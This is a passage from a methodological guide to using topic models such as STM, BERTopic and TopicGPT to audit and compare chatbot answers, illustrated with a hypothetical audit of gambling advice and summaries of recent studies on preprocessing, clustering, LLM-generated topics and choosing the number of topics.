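The topic makes up 6% of chatbot A's text and 10.5% of B's, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. C's share is about the same as A's. The auditor can add terms to the regression for the question, the date or whether the prompt mentions debt, so that the estimates compare the chatbots on responses that are alike in those respects. In the blog example, the regression coefficient for liberal blogs on a topic whose top words were "obama", "poll" and "mccain" was −0.0024, with a standard error of 0.0027. This difference of about a quarter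 of a percentage point could easily be due to chance.

The topic shares are estimates, but an ordinary regression would treat them as exact. By default, the *stm* software draws many plausible sets of shares from the fitted model, runs the regression on each set, and combines the results, which usually widens the confidence intervals.

Telling the model which chatbot wrote each response could bias a comparison of the chatbots. Roberts, Stewart and Airoldi accept that covariates like this introduce a mild bias, but argue that the gain in precision is worth it. They generated 50 artificial collections of 100 documents in which one topic's share rose and fell along a curve. STM recovered a recognisable version of the curve in essentially all 50, while LDA's estimates varied widely. This was a favourable test for STM, because the artificial documents came from a process much like the one it assumes.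 An auditor can check for a false difference by shuffling the chatbot labels and refitting the model several times. If the shuffled labels produce gaps as large as the real labels do, the real gaps are weak evidence that the chatbots differ.

Researchers have begun to use STM on language models' answers. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put 90 statistics questions to 15 language models and fitted one STM with 20 topics to all 1,350 explanations, letting topic prevalence depend on the language model, the exam, the type of question and whether it included an image. They pooled the explanations because 90 per language model would have given unstable topics, and topics from separate STMs could not have been compared directly. The same reasoning supports fitting one pooled model to the answers of the three gambling chatbots.

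### Preparing the text

Before fitting a topic model, the auditor decides what counts as a word. Both LDA and STM work only from the resulting counts, so neither can recover information lost at this step.

Stop words are very common words such as "the", "is" and "at", which most auditors delete. If kept, they tend to rank near the top of every topic, which makes the topics hard to tell apart. But standard English lists often include "not", "no" and "should", and removing these makes "you should use an unlicensed site" and "you should not use an unlicensed site" identical. In a regulated domain, it is worth checking the list by hand so that words that distinguish advice from a warning stay in the text. Standard lists also miss words that are common only in the corpus being studied. The largest topic in the political blogs had "one", "like" and "get" as its top words, and Roberts, Stewart and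 Tingley call it not very interpretable. Chatbot answers would probably produce a similar topic from "important", "consider" and "help".

Stemming cuts words down to a root, so that "bet", "bets" and "betting" count as one. This combines the counts of words that are rare in any single form and stops variants of one word from filling a topic's top ten. It can also merge words an auditor wants to keep apart, such as the "limits" in "deposit limits" and the "limited" in "limited-time offer". Related words can still end up with different stems. The widely used Porter stemmer turns "licensed" into "licens" but the British noun "licence" into "licenc", which would split their counts in a British gambling audit. Lemmatisation, which Tao and Shen used, reduces a word to its dictionary form ("using" becomes "use"), and the resulting topics are easier to read.

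Auditors usually drop rare words too, because a word that appears in only two or three documents gives little evidence about which words occur together. Roberts and colleagues set the minimum at 15 documents in their example. With that minimum, if the 60 gambling responses that recommend an unlicensed site name ten different sites, in six responses each, all ten names are removed before the model runs and no topic can contain them. If all 60 named the same site, its name would stay in the vocabulary. An auditor who is looking for brand names should list and read the discarded words.

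Topic models count single words, so they can split a phrase across topics. When Blei and colleagues modelled 16,000 news articles, the words of "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" ended up in several topics. The same could happen to "responsible gambling" and "cooling-off period". The usual remedy is to join such phrases into single units before fitting, so that "self-exclusion" becomes "self_exclusion". This gives clearer topics and can preserve some meaning that stop-word removal destroys, for example by keeping "not_licensed" as a unit. But each joined phrase also enlarges the vocabulary and leaves fewer occurrences of its component words, so joining hundreds of phrases can leave many units too rare to be useful.

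Jiang, Liu and Fisher (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic*, tested how much preparing the text changes the topics, using 14,238 survey answers from people who work in early childcare in the United States. They fitted STM to the raw text, to a version with 1,163 typing errors corrected, and to a corrected and stemmed version. Preparation left between 52% and 58% of the words. With 30 topics, they matched each topic from the raw text to its nearest counterpart from the corrected text and compared the top five words. Eight pairs shared two words, 18 shared one, and four shared none. Yet 79% of the top words across all topics were the same, so the corrections had mostly rearranged the same vocabulary into different topics. The average coherence score, which measures how well a topic's top words belong together, was −0.08 both times, so it did not reflect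 the change.

Those answers averaged under 16 words, and over a third had five or fewer, so correcting a single spelling could matter a lot. Chatbots write longer answers and seldom misspell words, so their topics may well be steadier. Jiang and colleagues also used only one random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices) for this comparison, so some of the difference may come from STM's general instability on short texts. Still, if topics can change this much when typing errors are corrected, an auditor should fit the model under at least two reasonable ways of preparing the text and report which topics appear every time.

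### Word order and repeated answers

Even with careful preparation, chatbot answers don't fit two of the assumptions behind LDA and STM very well.

Topic models built on word counts ignore word order. They cannot distinguish "Choose a site with a licence, not one with a large bonus" from "choose a site with a large bonus, not one with a licence", because both contain the same words the same number of times. This problem also affects text written by people, and it usually does little harm when mapping broad subjects. It matters more in an audit of a regulated domain, where the rules often depend on whether a sentence recommends something or warns against it. Word counts also omit the layout of chatbot answers, which fairly regularly includes headings, numbered lists and closing advice. A warning affects the counts equally whether it appears in the opening sentence or after 400 words of bonus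 offers, though users are probably more likely to read it at the top.

LDA and STM also assume that the words of a document are drawn independently once its mixture of topics is fixed. A standard 30-word disclaimer is closer to a single draw, but the models treat it as 30 pieces of evidence that those words belong together, so repeated wording readily forms its own topic.

The other assumption is that documents are independent of one another once the topics and priors are fixed. Twenty-five answers by one chatbot to one question plainly aren't independent, which affects the topics themselves as well as later comparisons. In the worked example, the model assigned "licence" to the licensing topic largely because 200 other occurrences were already there. If one question asked how to check a site's licence, its 75 responses could have supplied all 200 by using the word two or three times each.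 The forty-to-one evidence would then reflect how three chatbots answer that question, but it would also determine where "licence" goes in the answers to the other 39 questions.

The standard errors in the regression are usually too small. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the standard error on chatbot A's 6% would be about 0.014, not 0.004. Adding a term for each question to the formula only partly helps, because it removes the differences between questions but doesn't account for how the gap between two chatbots varies from one question to the next.

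McGee and colleagues had one answer from each model to each question, which avoids the problem of repeats. They resampled whole questions when they measured how similar the models' vocabulary was, but their formula for topic prevalence has no term for the individual question. Leaving it out probably does little harm to comparisons between models, since every model answered all 90 questions. But comparisons between exams, or between questions with and without images, rest on 90 questions, not 1,350 independent documents, so their intervals are likely to be too narrow.

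Miller's advice to work from the average for each question also applies to topic shares in the gambling audit. For each question, the auditor averages each topic's share over a chatbot's 25 answers, then compares the chatbots' averages.

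## Topics as clusters and as written descriptions

An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings even if they share no words, so "low stakes" and "small bets" can be close together, although a model that counts words would find no overlap between them. An auditor can compute an embedding for every response, look for groups of responses that lie close together, and treat each group as a topic. Words are used only afterwards, to describe what the responses in each group have in common.

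The best-known program of this kind is BERTopic, which Maarten Grootendorst introduced in 2022. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2026 study that applied BERTopic to British gamblers' comments on harm-prevention messages.

### BERTopic step by step

BERTopic has four steps, and an auditor can swap the tool used at any of them. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic* (Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas and applies the method to chatbot conversations.

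The auditor first computes an embedding for each response. The small model that Bhandarkar and colleagues chose produces 384 numbers per text. Embedding models accept only a limited length of text, so the auditor may have to truncate long responses, which would first remove advice at the end, such as the helpline passage in the gambling example. The auditor also has to decide whether to embed the response alone or together with the question. Prakash (2026), in *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic*, points out that a response alone doesn't show what the user wanted. But in an audit that repeats its questions, adding the question gives 75 responses an identical opening, and the clusters would probably follow the question list even more closely.

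Distances become less informative when each point has hundreds of coordinates, so the second step compresses the embeddings, often to about five numbers each. The usual tool is UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). It links each response to its nearest neighbours and gives each link the weight

exp(−(d − ρ) / σ),

where d is the distance to that neighbour, ρ is the distance to the closest neighbour of all, and σ is a scale that UMAP sets separately for each response. The closest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. If it is 0.2 away and σ is 0.1, a neighbour at 0.3 gets 0.37. UMAP then searches for an arrangement in fewer dimensions that preserves these links as well as possible.

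In the third step, an algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for crowded regions separated by emptier ones. In place of the plain distance between two responses, a and b, it uses

max(distance from a to b, core distance of a, core distance of b).

A response's core distance is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. With k = 10, two responses 0.2 apart in a crowded region might have core distances of 0.15 and 0.25, and HDBSCAN would treat them as 0.25 apart. If they were an isolated pair with core distances of 0.8 and 0.9, it would treat them as 0.9 apart. The algorithm tries a range of density thresholds, keeps the clusters that persist longest, and puts every other response in an outlier class. The auditor sets the minimum cluster size rather than the number of clusters, K, but the effect is much the same.

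This treatment of isolated points makes rare answers easy to miss. If the 60 answers that recommend an unlicensed site are spread over many questions and name ten different sites, they probably won't form their own cluster and will instead be scattered among other clusters or put in the outlier class.

The fourth step names the clusters. BERTopic joins all the responses in a cluster into one long document and scores each word by class-based TF-IDF, a measure that favours words common in one cluster and rare in the others:

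score = (f_wc / n_c) × ln(1 + A / f_w).

Here f_wc is the number of times word w appears in cluster c, n_c is the number of words in that cluster, f_w is the number of times w appears in all clusters together, and A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose BERTopic places 2,000 of the 3,000 gambling responses in 30 clusters. If each response has 150 words, the clusters contain 300,000 words in total, so A is 10,000. One cluster, about licensing, holds 80 responses, so its n_c is 12,000.

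| Word | Uses in the licensing cluster | Uses in all clusters | Share of the cluster's words | ln(1 + A / f_w) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| licence | 240 | 400 | 0.020 | 3.26 | 0.065 |
| site | 360 | 9,000 | 0.030 | 0.75 | 0.022 |
| helpline | 72 | 1,800 | 0.006 | 1.88 | 0.011 |

"Licence" ranks first although "site" appears more often. "Helpline" ranks low because it is equally common in every cluster, and it would rank low in most other clusters for the same reason. The topic names could therefore omit advice that 90% of the responses contain. That advice still makes the embeddings of those responses slightly more similar.

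BERTopic forms clusters before it counts words, so removing stop words when counting words changes the names of the clusters but not the clusters themselves. This is an advantage over LDA and STM, where removing stop words can change the topics.

### One topic per response

LDA divides a response among several topics, whereas standard BERTopic assigns it to one cluster or none. For example, a 400-word answer about choosing a betting site might have 180 words on licensing, 140 on odds and 80 on addiction. Its embedding reflects all three subjects, so it is likely to fall between their clusters. HDBSCAN may assign it to licensing, the largest part, or label it an outlier because it is too far from every cluster. Either way, the results don't show that the answer discussed addiction.

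If 300 of one chatbot's 1,000 responses look like this, an auditor could conclude that the chatbot rarely discusses addiction, even though at least 30% of its answers do. BERTopic measures prevalence as a share of responses, which seems closer to what a regulator wants than LDA's share of words, but it counts only each response's main subject. The helpline advice might not have a topic, because few responses are mainly about it.

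Wang, Saperstein and Pierson (2026), in *In your own words*, asked 1,004 people in the United States to describe their race, gender and sexual orientation in at least two or three sentences, and ran BERTopic on each set of answers. BERTopic left 29% of the answers about race unassigned, 17% of those about gender and 30% of those about sexual orientation. It put each of the remaining answers in only one cluster, which hid overlaps. Of 74 people who used the word "queer", 20 also used "bisexual", and no cluster could record both.

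BERTopic found the main ethnic groups in these answers, but no theme about not fully belonging, a feeling that people of different backgrounds mentioned while describing their ethnicity. Risk warnings in a regulated domain can likewise appear across subjects. A chatbot may warn about addiction in answers on odds, bonuses and payment methods, and a method that sorts answers by their main subject will tend to miss that warning.

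An auditor can remove the outlier class by using K-means, a clustering algorithm that assigns every response to its nearest cluster centre. Bhandarkar and colleagues tried this and went back to HDBSCAN because K-means forced conversations into clusters where they didn't fit. An auditor who keeps the outliers separate should report their number for each chatbot. A chatbot that writes long, wide-ranging answers will probably have more outliers, and its prevalence figures will depend on whether the total includes them, just as they depend on whether it includes refusals.

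### Splitting responses into sentences

A more direct remedy is to split the responses into sentences and treat each sentence as a document. If the gambling responses average 15 sentences, this gives 45,000 documents, and one topic per document becomes a fairly reasonable rule. The long answer about betting sites would have sentences in the licensing, odds and addiction clusters, and the helpline advice would probably form a very dense cluster. For each cluster, the auditor then counts the responses with at least one sentence in it. For the helpline, that would give the correct figure of 90%.

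A sentence like "It doesn't need one" means little without the sentence before it. An auditor could have a language model rewrite each response as a list of self-contained claims, such as "Site X doesn't need a licence", but this may introduce errors, so somebody would have to check the claims. Splitting responses into sentences also adds no independent evidence, since the sentences still come from 40 questions.

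Jiang and colleagues compared STM and BERTopic on the childcare workers' answers, which were about a sentence long, so their results give some idea of how well clustering works on texts this short. They ran each model with several versions of the text, six values of K and three random seeds, for a total of 144 runs. BERTopic's topics had an average coherence of 0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.08 for STM. BERTopic's topics were also much more stable. Correcting the typing errors rearranged most of STM's topics, but 27 of BERTopic's 30 kept at least four of their top five words.

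However, BERTopic assigned only 59% to 73% of the answers to a topic, depending on the version. Its scores therefore describe topics drawn from the answers that were easiest to group, which probably raises them. Jiang and colleagues also used fairly basic settings for STM. The two models shared about 40% of their top words, and no pair of topics shared more than two of their five top words, although topics from both models covered broad concerns such as housing, debt and health. An auditor who ran only one model would learn the broad concerns but could not treat the exact list of topics as a fact about the corpus.

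In their tests, an embedding model with 1,536 numbers per text gave lower coherence (0.07) than the default with 384, and it left out more answers. Attaching the survey question to each answer before embedding it raised coherence to 0.12. They used the combined text only to form the clusters, and named the clusters from the words in the original answers. An auditor working with sentences could attach the preceding sentence or the heading to each one in the same way.

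Jiang and colleagues still prefer STM for comparing groups, because an auditor can only count BERTopic's clusters afterwards. They suggest using BERTopic to find the topics and STM to test how they vary.

### Clusters in real chatbot conversations

Bhandarkar and colleagues treated each conversation, including the user's messages and the model's replies, as one document. They describe their source as LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected between April and August 2023. But one of the most frequent models in the data is a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, so at least some of the data probably came from a later collection. They adjusted the settings until they had 29 clusters they could interpret, including health advice, finance and business, and cooking.

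The researchers excluded about 24,000 conversations as outliers. They report that the ten largest topics cover more than 78% of conversations, but this figure is based only on the conversations that BERTopic classified, so the topics cover a smaller share of all conversations.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, clustered 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They call their method BERTopic, but it uses K-means instead of HDBSCAN. They embedded up to the first ten exchanges of each conversation as a vector of 3,072 numbers, then divided each country's conversations into 500 small clusters, which averaged about 59 conversations each in Pakistan. They then merged the most similar clusters step by step and stopped at a natural-looking break near 50, which gave 50 topics for India, 45 for Nigeria, 36 for Brazil and 53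 for Pakistan.

Starting with more clusters than needed lets narrow subjects form before merging begins, and it also left fewer conversations unplaced. The researchers broke up clusters that mixed several subjects and moved their conversations to other topics where the fit was good enough. The final topics covered 91% to 95% of conversations in each country.

The clusters showed uses that OpenAI's list of 24 categories does not show. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan (7.2% of conversations). Health and wellness was the largest in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%).

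Because each country had its own clusters, the researchers couldn't compare them directly. They sorted the clusters into ten common themes by matching keywords in their names, though they acknowledge that some names fit more than one theme. This raised health's share of Brazilian conversations from 9.2% to 17.3%. Both figures are correct at their own level of detail, but an auditor who compared one country's cluster with another's theme would find a difference that isn't there.

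### Topics that a language model writes

A third kind of topic is a short written description, such as "Deposit limits: explains how to cap spending on a betting account". TopicGPT, a method from 2023, gets these by prompting a language model. Feng, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Narratives of Patients With Cancer Using Large Language Models*, used a modified version on 3,169 online posts by people with cancer. Leaving aside the subtopics, which went through the same stages, the procedure was this:

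1. Propose. The model reads the posts, along with a few example topics, and suggests broad topics with a one-line description of each.
2. Merge. It combines duplicates and drops irrelevant topics.
3. Assign. It attaches topics from the final list to each post and quotes a sentence as evidence. It may not add new topics at this stage.
4. Correct. A further prompt asks it to review each pairing of topic and quotation.

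A post can receive several topics, which avoids BERTopic's main restriction. The quotation also helps in an audit because a simple program can check that it appears in the response, and a reader can judge whether it supports the topic.

Feng and colleagues ran the procedure with three language models. They compared the results with two researchers' labels for a random 10% of the posts, measuring how similar the labels' embeddings were (1 means they point in the same direction).

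| Language model | Broad topics | Times assigned | Subtopics | Times assigned | Similarity to human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42 | 6,559 | 58 | 7,326 | 0.63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17 | 4,986 | 28 | 5,347 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 1,205 | 21 | 7,972 | 0.52 |

The same posts yielded 12, 17 or 42 broad topics, depending on which model labelled them. DeepSeek assigned about two broad topics per post. GPT-4o assigned so few that at least 62% of posts must have received none, yet it assigned more subtopics than either of the other models. If an audit reported only the number of topics, its result would mostly reflect which model did the labelling.

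The models also mislabelled some posts. One patient asked what scars to expect after thyroid surgery, and the models assigned "Fear of medical procedures" and "Emotional and psychological impact". In a gambling audit, a similar error could label a plain explanation of odds as encouragement to bet. The human labels were also imperfect. The two researchers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and they overlooked worries about work and money that DeepSeek identified.

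Feng and colleagues fitted LDA and a K-means version of BERTopic as baselines, using the same number of topics as DeepSeek had found. The three methods' topics were about equally varied on the English posts, but TopicGPT's were clearly more varied on the 232 Chinese posts, scoring 0.76 against 0.53 for each of the other two. The researchers warn that small differences mean little because the measure compares a short label with a string of 15 keywords.

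### Missed documents and invented topics

A language model can write plausible topics based on only part of a corpus. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Topic Modeling* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this by measuring document coverage, the share of documents that contain at least one of the topics' words. With 15 topics of five words each, GPT-4 covered at most 40% of a set of tweets, 66% of news items and 75% of programming questions. The best conventional models, all versions of LDA, covered 58%, 76% and 84%.

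GPT-4's topics were nevertheless the most coherent in every test, so coherence scores did not reflect the gap in coverage. Coverage is a rough measure, since a document can be about a topic without using any of its five words. Coverage was generally better when the model processed batches of documents separately and merged the results than when it updated one running list.

Doi and colleagues found few invented topics. In nearly all tests, more than 95% of the topic words appeared in the documents, and most of the rest were synonyms or related forms. In *Addressing Topic Granularity and Hallucination in Large Language Models for Topic Modelling*, Mu, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave four models 100 sports posts, asked for topics related to COVID-19, and told the models to say if there were none. When the prompt gave no example topics, one of the two Llama models invented a COVID-19 topic for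 68% of the posts, the other for 49%, Mistral-7B for 13%, and GPT-3.5 for none.

These models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the test is still worth copying. A gambling auditor could ask the labelling model to find mortgage advice in a sample of responses that contain none, and count how often it reports finding some.

Mu and colleagues also showed why the merging step is necessary. When they asked GPT-3.5 for up to three topics for each of 1,000 newsgroup posts, it returned about 3,000 different topics, many of them near-duplicates. Adding example topics to the prompt hardly helped. A version of Mistral-7B that they trained to name topics consistently produced 433, compared with 2,646 from the original model with the same prompt.

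Merging can also go too far. When Wang and colleagues ran TopicGPT on the answers about race, it produced only two themes: "Cultural Identity", which applied to 99% of the answers, and "Agriculture". For sexual orientation it produced more than 50, including both "Sexuality" and "Sexual Orientation". With the default settings, which stop the search once new themes become rare, changing the order of the answers changed the themes. An auditor using TopicGPT should therefore run it several times, shuffling the answers each time.

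Wang and colleagues' own method instead trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each embedding with a few active features from a fixed set, here at most four out of 32. A language model reads the answers that score highest on a feature and describes what they share. It then checks every answer against every description, so no answer is left out and one answer can have many themes.

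The method still misses uncommon themes. When the researchers read 100 answers of each kind, the themes it had missed generally appeared in 1% to 10% of them. Discrimination, for instance, came up in 5% of the answers about race. Doubling the number of features recovered many of these themes but also produced more duplicates. The 60 bad recommendations in the gambling corpus make up 2% of it, which is within the range where the method misses themes.

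### When one model describes another

Using a language model to describe a chatbot's answers risks circularity, because both learned from much the same text and may have similar biases about what to mention. If a chatbot wrongly describes an unlicensed casino as reputable, a labelling model that makes the same mistake could file the answer under "Recommends trusted sites". If both treat a closing disclaimer as routine, the topics may leave it out. The risk is greatest when the chatbot and the labelling model come from the same company or are the same model.

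Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that some of their other results depend on an OpenAI model sorting conversations into OpenAI's categories, so the instrument "shares a vendor with the product being measured". For the topics, they used Google's embeddings, had GPT-4o mini draft the names and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them, and then reviewed the names themselves. An OpenAI model still wrote the first description of conversations with an OpenAI product, and a judge from another company may miss some of the same errors.

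They also compared the OpenAI model's classifications with a human reader's on 194 conversations. The two agreed well on whether a conversation was for work, study or personal use (a kappa of 0.82), but much less on whether the user was asking, giving a task or expressing feelings (0.55). The human reader confirmed only 35% of the conversations that the model had labelled as expressing feelings. A model's labels can be reliable for one question and poor for another about the same text, so an auditor needs a human check for each kind of label.

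Neither this study nor Feng and colleagues' measured how much the topics were affected by similarity between the labelling model and the model that wrote the text. An auditor could get some indication by labelling the same responses with models from two or three companies and checking whether each model's labels are more favourable to its own company's chatbot.

### Choosing among the methods

A Cambridge study suggests that no score can determine which method to use. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways, summarised in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026). Five experts read the documents closely. A topic model returned 14 rough topics at very little cost, but with no quotations to support them. A custom version of GPT-4, following a written protocol, produced 713 codes (short labels for passages), each with a quotation, and the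 researchers built 12 themes from them. A script that sent each document to GPT separately produced 473 codes.

All four approaches found the same core subjects, including human rights and security. They differed in depth, cost and how easy their results were to check, and Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for preferring one. The experts noticed unstated assumptions in the documents that the models missed.

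The scripted version, which looked the most automatic, initially produced 57 overlapping themes. The researchers then wrote criteria for merging them and ended up with nine. In their view, whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist. In a gambling audit, that person would decide whether "welcome bonuses" and "pressure to keep betting" are one topic or two, which might matter a great deal to a regulator.

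## Choosing the number of topics

The number of topics, K, often determines whether "welcome bonuses" and "pressure to keep betting" become one topic or two, and researchers have no standard way to choose K. *When methods matter* (Gad, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 accounting and finance studies that used LDA. The studies that reported K used between 8 and 150 topics. Several used the K that scored best on a statistical measure, one used the K that best predicted financial misreporting, and one used the same K as an earlier paper.

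### What K changes in the gambling corpus

An auditor could reasonably model the 3,000 gambling responses with 5, 15 or 60 topics. For each number of topics, the table gives the average topic size and the merging and splitting to expect.

| K | Average topic | Likely to share a topic | Likely to have separate topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 responses | Licences, bonuses and payment methods; spending limits and addiction treatment | Choosing a site and getting help |
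| 15 | 200 responses | Deposit limits and time limits; bank cards and e-wallets | Licences and bonuses; spending limits and addiction treatment |
| 60 | 50 responses | Subjects that few responses mention | Differently worded answers to the same question |

With 5 topics, a chatbot that gives budgeting tips but never mentions treatment could look the same as one that covers both. With 60, there are more topics than questions, so some topics may reflect only one chatbot's different wording. The 60 recommendations of an unlicensed site would make up at most 10% of an average topic with 5 topics and at most 30% with 15. With 60 topics, they could fill a topic of their own, but only if they share distinctive words, such as the name of a single site.

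### Choosing K by a score

One common rule is to fit the model to part of the corpus and test how well it predicts the words in the rest. The result is the held-out likelihood, which researchers often convert to perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−total log probability of the held-out words / number of held-out words).

A perplexity of 500 means that the model is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 500 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Researchers choose the number of topics (K) with the lowest perplexity, or the number beyond which adding topics lowers perplexity only slightly. One study in Gad and colleagues' review tried 2 to 120 topics and settled on 60 for the latter reason. Choosing K by perplexity optimises prediction, which can conflict with readability. Gad and colleagues cite experiments from 2009 in which models that predicted text better had topics that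 people found harder to interpret.

The score may also keep improving as K grows. *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* (2026), a study of masculinity in English-language fiction, fitted models with 2 to 15 topics, and the held-out likelihood kept improving up to 15. Repeated questions make this problem worse in an audit. If the auditor holds out a random tenth of the responses, about 67 of the 75 answers to each question remain in the training set, and having many narrow topics will help predict the held-out answers. Holding out every response to some of the questions is a fairer test.

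A second rule uses coherence, which measures how well a topic's top words belong together. Researchers plot average coherence against K and choose either the peak or the bend, where the curve changes slope. In the fiction study, coherence was highest at small K, with local peaks at 5 and 9. Broad topics that mix several subjects can still score well because their top words are common and often appear together. Choosing a bend makes the result depend less on one high score, but people usually find it by eye and may disagree about where it is.

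For clusters of embeddings, an auditor can use the silhouette score. For each response, a is the average distance to the other responses in its cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

so a response with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. The auditor averages the scores and chooses the K with the highest average, which favours compact, well-separated clusters. In the gambling corpus, the silhouette score could easily peak near K = 40 and return the question list.

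The remaining approach is to read the topics at several values of K and choose the most useful set. *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* chose K = 12 because the 12-topic model was the smallest that gave separate topics to the types of masculinity scholars already distinguish. With 10 or fewer topics, the aristocratic and Christian types shared one. This approach lets the purpose of the study guide the choice of K, but a reader who expects certain topics will tend to prefer the K that produces them.

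### Refitting on new seeds and new samples

LDA and many clustering programs start from random choices, so an auditor can refit the model with several seeds at each K, match the topics between runs, and prefer values of K at which most topics recur. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) chose 20 topics this way, although stability was also high above 25. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) compared each topic with the topics from five other seeds. It used stability and coherence to narrow the range of settings, then chose the number of topics by reading.

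The auditor can also resample the questions, as when estimating prevalence, and refit the topic model on each sample. A topic that disappears whenever a particular question is left out depends on that question.

Gad and colleagues refitted two LDA models on 46 seeds each and counted two topics as a match if they shared at least six of their top ten words. On average, 25 of the smaller model's 35 topics (71%) had a match in another run, as did 267 of the larger model's 400 (67%). For clustering, *TriTopic* (2026) reports an adjusted Rand index of about 0.72 between runs of standard programs, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The paper proposes a rival method, which is a reason for some caution about its figure for the standard programs.

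A small K isn't necessarily more stable. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) fitted LDA on ten seeds at several values of K and measured how much the seed changed documents' positions relative to one another. The seed mattered most at K = 5 and least at K = 200. Gad and colleagues instead compared the words in the topics and found slightly more agreement in the smaller model. Two models can have different topics and still place documents in nearly the same arrangement, so an auditor should measure the stability of the result the report will use, which is usually the difference in prevalence between chatbots.

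### Minimum cluster size and merging

In HDBSCAN, the minimum cluster size sets an upper limit on K. With 3,000 responses, a minimum of 100 allows at most 30 clusters, and a minimum of 25 allows at most 120. A minimum of 100 also prevents the 75 answers to one question from forming their own cluster, and any minimum above 60 does the same for the 60 bad recommendations.

Gad and colleagues fitted 159 versions of BERTopic, varying the embedding model, the minimum cluster size (from 25 to 400) and other settings. Average coherence ranged from 0.486 to 0.764.

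Merging clusters afterwards changes the number of topics again. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, the point where merging stopped determined how many topics each country had. An auditor who merges clusters should report the minimum cluster size and the number of clusters before and after merging.

### Does a corpus have a true K?

Researchers can test whether refitting a model helps to identify the number of topics (K) by using artificial text, where they know K. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) generated 50 corpora from 10 topics each and fitted LDA to every corpus with 50 seeds. Instability across seeds usually reached a minimum, levelled off or changed noticeably near K = 10, so refitting gives some evidence about K. But the paper warns against treating the minimum as the true number, and coherence could favour fewer topics. LDA was also better at repeating its topics than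 at recovering the original ones, so a topic that appears with every seed may still be wrong.

Those corpora had a true K because the researchers had built it in. The gambling responses have no built-in K, so one could argue for 40 topics, one per question, or for 120, one for each pairing of question and chatbot.

Many researchers therefore treat K as a resolution, like the scale of a map, so a model with few topics can be coarse without being wrong. When K was raised from 20 to 40 in the COVID-19 study, sleep problems, stroke and stem cells gained their own topics. For the company reports that Gad and colleagues studied, a model with 50 topics had one for health and safety, while a model with 100 had separate topics for the safety of students, public transport and workplaces.

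A corpus of real text probably has no true K, but some values are clearly unsuitable for a given question. If a regulator wants to know whether chatbots direct people with a gambling problem to treatment, a model that combines treatment and budgeting tips in one topic won't help. The misreporting study in Gad and colleagues' review used 31 topics because that number predicted misreporting best, but that reason would not apply to a study of what companies write about climate change.

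### Are differences in coherence larger than chance?

Published choices of K sometimes rest on small differences in coherence. In *Peer Support in Online Women’s Health Communities*, Tuz Zaman, Ul Hasan and colleagues (2026) fitted LDA to 4,995 Reddit posts with K from 5 to 25. Coherence was highest at K = 15, at 0.4795, compared with 0.4513 at K = 8, 0.4377 at K = 10, 0.4638 at K = 16 and 0.4516 at K = 20. The researchers describe the scores at 13, 14 and 21 to 23 as comparable. They report one random seed.

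The gap between 15 and 16 topics is 0.0157. Suppose that changing the seed gives coherence scores with a standard deviation of 0.01 (an invented figure). The difference between two single fits would then have a standard deviation of

√2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.014,

and a gap of 0.0157 would be unremarkable. Picking the best of 21 values adds to the problem. If all 21 were equally good, the highest score would still be about 0.019 above the average by luck alone. The real variation may be smaller, but only refitting the models would show this.

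Tuz Zaman and colleagues also read the topics, which gives their choice better support. Models with fewer topics merged discussions of endometriosis with general accounts of pain, and models with more topics split birth control into topics that differed little. Still, their finding that "Pain & Doctor Visits" was the most prevalent topic depends partly on K. That topic grows if a model merges endometriosis into it, and it could lose first place if a model splits it in two, even though the posts are the same.

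Wass, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era*, modelled 268,347 posts on X, tried 3 to 12 topics, and chose 10 from the trend in coherence and from reading. When they refitted the 10-topic model on four seeds, the order of the keywords varied but the main themes stayed the same. They describe this agreement but do not give a stability score. The check makes the themes more credible, but because it covered only K = 10, it can't show whether 10 topics really scored better than 9 or 11.

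Gad and colleagues found that scores varied little across their 46 seeds, and that the difference between the 35-topic and 400-topic models was unlikely to be due to chance. Those topic counts are far apart, so the result is little help in choosing between neighbouring values such as 15 and 16. Although the scores were steady, about 10 of the 35 topics had no match in a typical second run.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, chose the number of topics, K, at the point where two coherence curves bent. They had GPT-4o propose topics for 214,646 fact-checked claims. For each candidate K, it processed 15 random batches of 5,000 claims, then merged the 15 topic lists into one. Both curves bent at K = 8. GPT-4o then assigned each claim to one of the eight topics or to none, and 8.5% of claims fitted none.

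Eight topics suit the paper's purpose of showing the broad areas that misinformation covers, such as politics (nearly 30% of claims) and health (17.3%). A slightly different K would probably have given much the same overview. Eight would be too few to compare claims about vaccines with claims about cancer, regardless of where the curves bent.

### How K changed a finding about company reports

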